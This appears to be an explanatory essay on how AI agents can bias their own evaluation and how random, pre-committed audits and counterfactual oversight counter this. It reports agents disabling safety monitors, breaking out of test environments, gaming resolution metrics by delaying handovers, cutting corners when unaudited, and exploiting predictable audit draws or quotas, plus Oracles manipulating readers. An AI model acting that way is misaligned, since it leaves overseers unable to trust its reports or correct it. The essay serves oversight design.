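Even with a generous window, a manufacturer can count only the crashes it hears about. Tesla's cars can send crash data automatically, but only if they have a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna. Tesla mostly receives this data when an airbag or similar safety device deploys, and NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. NHTSA investigators also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned about through this system.

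Some manufacturers learn of crashes through telemetry, while others rely more on customers to report them. According to NHTSA's crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company with good telemetry may report more crashes than one without it simply because it knows about more of them. If two manufacturers each had 1,000 reportable crashes, but one learned of 90% and the other of 30%, the first would appear to have three times as many. A regulator that ranked companies by these counts would give them a reason to collect less data.

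Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so the counts can't be turned into crash rates or used to tell whether one system is safer than another. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The order is meant to find crashes that need investigation, and a biased sample can still be useful for that.

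### Ratings and resolved conversations

User ratings are also incomplete, because most users never leave one. Unhappy users are often the most likely to respond, which makes an agent look worse than it is. But if the agent affects who is asked for a rating, the ratings can also make it look better than it is.

Suppose the software company has a second agent that answers customers' questions and solves the problem in 700 of 1,000 conversations. The agent invites a rating whenever a customer thanks it, which is a natural time to ask, so 30% of the customers with solved problems leave a rating but only 5% of the others do. If every rating is accurate, the company receives 210 good ratings and 15 bad ones, and reports 93% satisfaction. If separate software sent the invitation after every conversation, the agent would no longer influence who is asked, although customers would still decide whether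 to answer.

The number of conversations counted as "resolved" depends on how the company treats customers who leave without responding. In another hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 500 customers confirm that the answer worked, 200 ask for a human, and 300 leave without doing either. If a conversation counts as resolved only when the customer confirms it, the rate is 50%. If it counts as resolved unless the customer asks for a human, the rate is 80%. Assuming that the agent solved none of the problems of customers who asked for a human, the share of customers whose problem it solved could be anywhere between these two figures.

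The second definition counts a conversation as resolved even if the customer gives up. If the agent keeps suggesting things to try before it offers a handover, 100 of the 200 customers who wanted a human might leave instead. The resolution rate would then rise from 80% to 90%, with no more problems solved. An agent trained to raise this rate could learn to delay handovers without aiming to mislead the company, because each extra suggestion causes some more conversations to count as resolved.

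Some definitions include a waiting period, so a conversation no longer counts as resolved if the customer returns within, say, three days. This works like the window for crashes. A short period misses customers who discover on the fourth day that the fix didn't work, while a long one picks up unrelated questions. Neither catches customers who never return because they have switched to another supplier. To learn about them, the company would have to contact a random sample of the silent 300.

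### When the agent affects the monitor itself

The examples so far assume that the monitor is running. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety-monitoring systems during internal coding jobs. The company said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for their behaviour.

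For estimating risk, the gap in the record matters more than its cause. When serious incidents are rare, a few unmonitored episodes can affect the estimate more than all the monitored ones. Suppose a company monitors 9,950 of 10,000 episodes and finds no serious incidents. If the other 50 were missing by chance, the company could be 95% confident that the incident rate was below about 0.03%. But if the agent's own actions turned the monitor off, those 50 may be unlike the rest. In the worst case, all 50 contain an incident, and the rate across all 10,000 episodes is 0.5%, more than 16 times that limit.

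The Next Web, a technology news site, argued in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had found cases of agents breaking out of their test environments through manual audits and outside researchers, never through automated detection. Anthropic's cases came from an audit of 141,006 evaluation runs. This is a reason to doubt that a lack of alerts means nothing has happened, but the list of known breakouts is also affected by selection. If automated monitoring stops an attempt early, the attempt may never become a breakout that a company has to disclose, so the list will mostly contain breakouts that monitoring failed to stop.

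## How can evaluators choose episodes so that the agent has no say?

The agent can't influence the sample if every episode has the same chance of receiving a score, whatever the agent does and whatever it can predict. Let R again be 1 if an episode receives a score, and let H stand for everything the agent knows or does, including whether its patch works. The condition is

P(R = 1 | H) = q,

where q is a rate that the evaluator picked in advance, such as 5%. R and the outcome are then independent, so their covariance is zero and only chance error remains. This holds whatever the agent's motives are.

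The software company can use a higher rate for some tickets, such as those involving payments. If it does, it has to set each ticket's rate before the agent starts and weight each score by the inverse of that ticket's rate.

### Four steps

| Step | Influence it removes |
|---|---|
| Assign each ticket and register the episode before the agent sees it | Choosing tasks, and dropping episodes unnoticed |
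| Keep the records where the agent can't edit them | Affecting which episodes receive a score by losing or changing records |
| Draw the sample after the episode ends | Affecting which episodes receive a score by reacting to the draw |
| Fix the stopping rule and the denominator beforehand | Affecting when scoring ends |

The company's own software has to assign the tickets. If agents claim tickets from a shared list and the register records tickets only once they are claimed, each agent has already chosen its own mix of tasks. The register should also list tickets rather than sessions. Otherwise, an agent that splits one easy ticket into five sessions would add five successes to the total.

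The records need to include a copy of the patch as it was when the episode ended. Otherwise the agent could tidy up its work between the draw and the review.

A draw at the start would also give an unbiased estimate, provided the agent never learned the result. But sampled episodes may differ in some way that the agent can notice, such as more detailed logging. Drawing after the episodes end avoids this problem, although the company then has to store the full record of every episode until the draw.

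For the last step, the company could write down that it will score 50 of the month's 1,000 registered episodes by assignment, meaning that any episode without a patch counts as a failure. If it wants the option to stop early, it can review the drawn episodes in random order and use an e-process.

### What a random audit catches

Suppose the company audits each episode independently with a probability of 5%. If the agent produces n bad episodes, the chance that at least one is audited is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 95% for 60 bad episodes. More generally, if the audit probability is q, the chance of auditing at least one bad episode reaches 95% after about 3/q bad episodes.

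A random 5% audit misses a single bad episode 95% of the time. If there are ten, it misses all of them 60% of the time. It also measures the success rate imprecisely when there are few tickets. With 1,000 tickets, the audit produces 50 scores and a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 10,000 tickets, the margin is about 4 points. A company that has already reviewed most of its patches does better to follow up a random sample of the rest.

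These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad episode they see. If they miss half, a 5% audit works like a 2.5% audit, and about 120 bad episodes must occur before the company has the same chance of catching one.

An audit can also deter. Suppose cutting a corner gains the agent g if nobody audits the episode and costs it L if somebody does. Cutting corners is a losing bet if

qL > (1 − q)g,

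so at q = 5% the loss must be more than 19 times the gain.

| Audit rate | Bad episodes needed for a 95% chance of catching one | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | about 300,000 | 99,999 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 20% | 14 | 4 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 |

A person who fails an audit can lose a job or a licence, but it is less obvious what an AI agent loses. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a modest definition, under which a model has an incentive to do something only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. On this view, an audit deters an agent only if the result feeds back into training. Suppose an initial checker gives every patch that passes its tests a reward of 1, and human reviewers audit 5% of patches. To discourage patches that merely fool the checker, the reviewers' penalty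 has to be larger than 19. Such a large, rare penalty would probably make training erratic.

### Inspection games

The audit rate has been fixed so far, but in practice an inspector decides whether each inspection is worth the effort, and the party being inspected knows this. Game theorists call this contest an *inspection game*. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied an early version in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), where he asked how to spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

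In the simplest inspection game, one player chooses whether to obey a rule and the other chooses whether to inspect. As *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains, both players randomise in the only equilibrium, so violations and inspections both sometimes occur.

Suppose a review costs the company $50 and catching a bad patch saves it $500. If the agent cuts corners in fewer than 10% of episodes, reviews cost more than they save, so the company stops reviewing. The agent then cuts corners more often, until reviews save more than they cost again. At equilibrium, the agent cuts corners in 10% of episodes and the company reviews a fraction g/(g + L) of them, where g is the agent's gain from cutting corners in an unreviewed episode and L is its loss from doing so in a reviewed one. If L is 19 times g, the company reviews 5% of episodes.

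Doubling the penalty to 38 times the gain lowers the balancing audit rate to 2.6%, but the agent still cuts corners 10% of the time, because how often it does so depends only on the company's costs. Agarwal and colleagues derive the same result for a model that writes answers and a second model that decides whether to audit them. When both models are learning, they may not settle at the balance point.

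Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards during training. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, the controller cut hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, it cut them by 32% compared with a fixed reward.

A simpler solution is for the company to commit to an audit rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) builds on Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s on "inspector leadership", where the inspector announces a random schedule and has to stick to it. The other side then obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. The company could do this by having software select episodes for audit at random, at a fixed rate slightly above 5%. If this deters the agent, the audits may look wasteful, because the company pays $2,500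 to review 50 of every 1,000 episodes and finds no cut corners. A manager who reduces the audit budget for that reason gives the agent an incentive to cut corners again.

Von Stengel's analysis also shows why a visible quota is risky. The inspected party can count visits, so once the inspector has used up the quota, it can violate safely in any remaining week. Suppose there is one inspection in four weeks, at most one violation, and a penalty for being caught that equals the gain from an undetected violation. The inspector's best schedule places the inspection in each of the first three weeks with a probability of 20% and in the last week with a probability of 40%. Even against this schedule, the inspected party's expected gain is 0.6 times the value of an undetected violation.

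An agent that can see its own reviews could exploit a monthly quota in the same way. The company can prevent this by drawing each episode independently, so that past reviews don't help the agent predict future ones, or by drawing the whole month's sample after the month ends.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits in addition to audits triggered by suspicious behaviour, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

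### Training only on the audited episodes

The penalty has to be 19 times the gain because a bad patch still earns reward when its episode isn't audited. If training uses only the audited episodes, an unaudited bad patch earns no reward, and any penalty in the audited episodes is enough to discourage bad patches.

This is close to *counterfactual oversight*, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. An evaluator scores a random subset of a system's decisions and keeps training the system on them. The subset is chosen after the system has acted, so any decision may be scored. As long as the system can't predict which decisions will be chosen, its training episodes can't differ systematically from the rest. A habit of handing over, like that of the controller trained on τ²-bench data, would gain nothing, because it would not change an episode's chance of getting a proper score.

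Christiano also described a version for systems that act too quickly for people to approve each step. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital, the system has a small random chance, say 0.001%, of consulting a person before each action, and the person can take hours to answer. The system always acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. A fleet of machines making ten million decisions a day would consult people about 100 times a day.

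According to the essay, two things keep the rate from falling to zero. People who are never consulted forget what they are supposed to do, and the system needs real answers to learn from. The first problem is mild, since one person can oversee thousands of machines and still review a few decisions a day. The second depends on how well the system already understands people. For example, someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" knows not to drop them without seeing examples of dropped boxes.

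### Answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on safe interruptibility, applied a similar idea to an *Oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. If an Oracle is rewarded for accurate forecasts that people read, it can earn rewards by making forecasts that come true because people believe them. An Oracle that is capable enough might also use its answers to persuade people to release it.

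Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual Oracle*, which receives a score only when a chance event, called an erasure, hides its answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the true result and compares the two. When there is no erasure, the Oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

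where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the true result, o is the Oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score to an honest forecast. The zeros do no harm here, unlike those in the τ²-bench data, because no answer can change the chance of an erasure.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When a forecast was published, the company's actual profit was 70% of what it would have been without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 with no forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 would raise its profit to 7.8, and publishing a forecast of 10.5 would raise it to 10.5. An Oracle scored on published answers could therefore learn to forecast 10.5. The counterfactual Oracle learned to forecast 6. Its error fell to zero in the erased episodes but not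 in the ones where people saw the answer.

The erasures were random, but accuracy in the scored episodes was still a misleading guide to accuracy in the others, because hiding the answer changed the result. Evaluators can therefore rely on a random draw only if scoring doesn't change the episode. Reviewing a patch after the agent has finished meets this condition, but withholding the patch from customers during the review might not.

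The design also has practical restrictions. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to give the treatment after an erasure, or there is no result to score. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second Oracle, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the Oracle uses for planning.

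Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that Armstrong's and Christiano's proposals share one idea, since an "erasure" just means that the episode was randomly selected for training. Wei Dai adds that the system must keep learning while in use, so that it can adjust as the questions change, and that its answers must not affect the correct answers used to score it. The main difference is that Christiano's version predicts a person's judgement, while an Oracle can forecast anything that an automatic system can check later.

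### Objections and replies

Scoring may be too rare to teach the system much. At a rate of 0.001%, the software company would score one ticket in every 100,000, which is useless for a company with 1,000 tickets. Christiano proposes sharing the data among many similar systems. The company could also train the agent on ordinary examples first and use random scoring to correct it later, or raise the rate for risky tickets.

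The draw may also be predictable. Some monitoring software decides which records to keep by applying a formula to an ID number, and an agent that knew the formula and its ID number could work out whether anyone would read its record. If an agent can recognise half of the audited episodes in advance and behaves well in those, the audit will measure only about half the true rate of misconduct.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) credits Blackwell and Hodges with coining the term "selection bias" in 1957 for how often a researcher could correctly guess which treatment the next patient would get. Evaluators can easily prevent similar guessing in audits by having a separate machine draw a fresh random number after each episode ends to decide whether to audit it.

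Random scoring is weakest against harm in the episodes that nobody scores. An agent that deletes a customer's database has a 95% chance of escaping a 5% audit, and even if the episode is audited, the review comes too late to prevent the deletion. For actions that can't be undone, the company needs a check before they take effect. In Christiano's version, the system consults its prediction of a person's judgement before every action, but this protects people only if the prediction is accurate. He also concedes that an autonomous system trying to cut people out of the process would have many chances to do so, whether or not episodes are selected at random.

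A fourth difficulty is that the scoring happens on a physical machine, which a capable enough system might tamper with. The researcher Alex Turner raised this in reply to a post by Wei Dai, who had argued that a simple, isolated scoring system leaves nothing to cheat. Christiano answered that the usual training method, which adjusts the model after each scored episode, wouldn't push it towards tampering. The danger is a model that has picked up some other goal during training. Wei Dai later changed his mind about part of his claim.

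Evan Hubinger suggested that the model might pursue good results in later episodes, which would give it a reason to influence them. Some training methods reward this directly, including the population-based training in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Hubinger thought the tendency could also arise without such methods, while Wei Dai expected ordinary training to remove it, but neither offered an experiment. Selecting episodes at random can't resolve this question, because it controls which episodes are scored but not which goals the model learns.

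### When an interested party collects the evidence

Economists have studied what happens when a company with a stake in the results runs the tests. Their models describe people and firms that calculate what benefits them. The models apply to an AI agent only to the extent that training has made it behave as if it does this too, though some of the arithmetic holds even if it doesn't.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, consider a drug company that pays for research and wants approval whether or not its drug works. All its results are public, but it decides when to stop the research. If the regulator can only accept or reject what it receives, the company stops as soon as the results are just strong enough for the regulator to approve.

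Suppose 30% of an agent's patches work, the agent can run as many tests as it likes, and a reviewer approves any patch that is at least 50% likely to work. The agent tests each patch until the evidence either puts its chance of working at 50% or shows that it is broken. Out of 100 patches, the reviewer approves all 30 that work and 30 of the 70 that are broken. Half of the 60 approved patches are therefore broken, even though the reviewer accurately estimated each patch's chance of working.

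When research costs nothing and nobody is in a hurry, Henry and Ottaviani find that the regulator can eliminate both kinds of error by committing to a standard in advance. When research is expensive, a regulator that doesn't pay for it demands too much, companies abandon good drugs, and society can be better off letting the company decide when to apply. A coding agent's test runs usually cost little, so the case for committing to a standard in advance is strong, but it is weaker for evaluations that take weeks.

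Selective reporting doesn't always hurt a reader who expects it. Di Tillio and colleagues compare one random result with the best of several, when the reader knows how many there were. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of ten results is too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59 times that of a single result. A reader who subtracts the average error is therefore better informed. With exponential errors, which have a longer upper tail, the best result varies more than a single result, and the reader is worse off.

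This result is of little use for agent evaluation. The theorem doesn't cover pass/fail scores, and if a patch works half the time, the best of ten runs is a pass 99.9% of the time, so a reported pass gives almost no information about the patch. The reader also has to know how many runs there were, which requires a complete log, and with a complete log there is no need to select runs at all. Even when scores follow a bell curve, the average of all ten results is more precise than the best one, with a standard deviation of only 0.32.

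### Tests that don't pay for bad work

Another approach is to design the test so that a company has no reason to take it if it knows its product is bad. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drug trial that costs $10 million and wrongly approves a useless drug 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every good one, and the trial detected good ones 80% of the time, 56% of approved drugs would be useless. Lowering the error rate to 0.5% would make testing useless drugs unprofitable again.

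Bates and colleagues then let the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. A company with a useless drug can't profit on average if its expected reward is at most the trial's cost, C. The reward divided by C then has an expected value of at most 1 when the drug is useless, so it is by definition an e-value.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the result to companies that choose when to stop. If the regulator pays once, at the end, the contracts that deter useless drugs are exactly those whose rewards, divided by C, form an e-process. The regulator can also pay in stages. For example, if the entry cost is $10 million, it could grant $100 million when the evidence first reaches 20 and another $500 million when it first reaches 100. A useless drug reaches these levels with probabilities of at most 1/20 and 1/100,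 so its expected reward is at most $5 million from each stage, or $10 million in total.

An AI agent usually faces no penalty for submitting work. Without one, submitting a worthless patch raises the agent's expected reward if the patch has any chance of approval, however strict the checker is. A developer could deduct a small amount of reward for each submission during training. If the checker wrongly approves 5% of broken patches and approval earns a reward of 1, the deduction would have to be at least 0.05 to remove the expected gain from submitting a broken patch. Like any e-process, the contracts also don't protect against runs that disappear.

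### Keeping the tasks unpredictable

Randomness can also affect what developers train their models to do. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer who may know more. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator instead scores the model on one task drawn from a private set, the developer's best response is to prepare for every task it thinks might be in that set. These can include tasks the evaluator does not know about.

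The benefit depends on the developer's beliefs and shrinks as the developer learns which tasks come up. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on this loss proportional to m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number that matter. With 400 tasks and one revealed per round, the limit reaches 20% of its maximum after 100 rounds. Revealing four per round raises that to 50%, but halves the chance error in each round's score. The evaluator can recover the benefit by finding and filling gaps in its own tasks.

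In a simulation based on MMLU-Pro benchmark questions, the evaluator knew 90 of 400 tasks, which covered four of the eight skills. Developers who knew about most of the skills and could practise on enough tasks came close to the best possible result under random scoring. Publishing more of the 90 tasks didn't help.

These results are about companies deciding what to train, not about an agent during an episode. The leakage would also occur with an agent that keeps notes between episodes, because it could learn what evaluators tend to ask. Truong and colleagues note that private tests make it harder for the public to check a result. An evaluator could publish tasks after using them, but would then need a steady supply of new ones. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.
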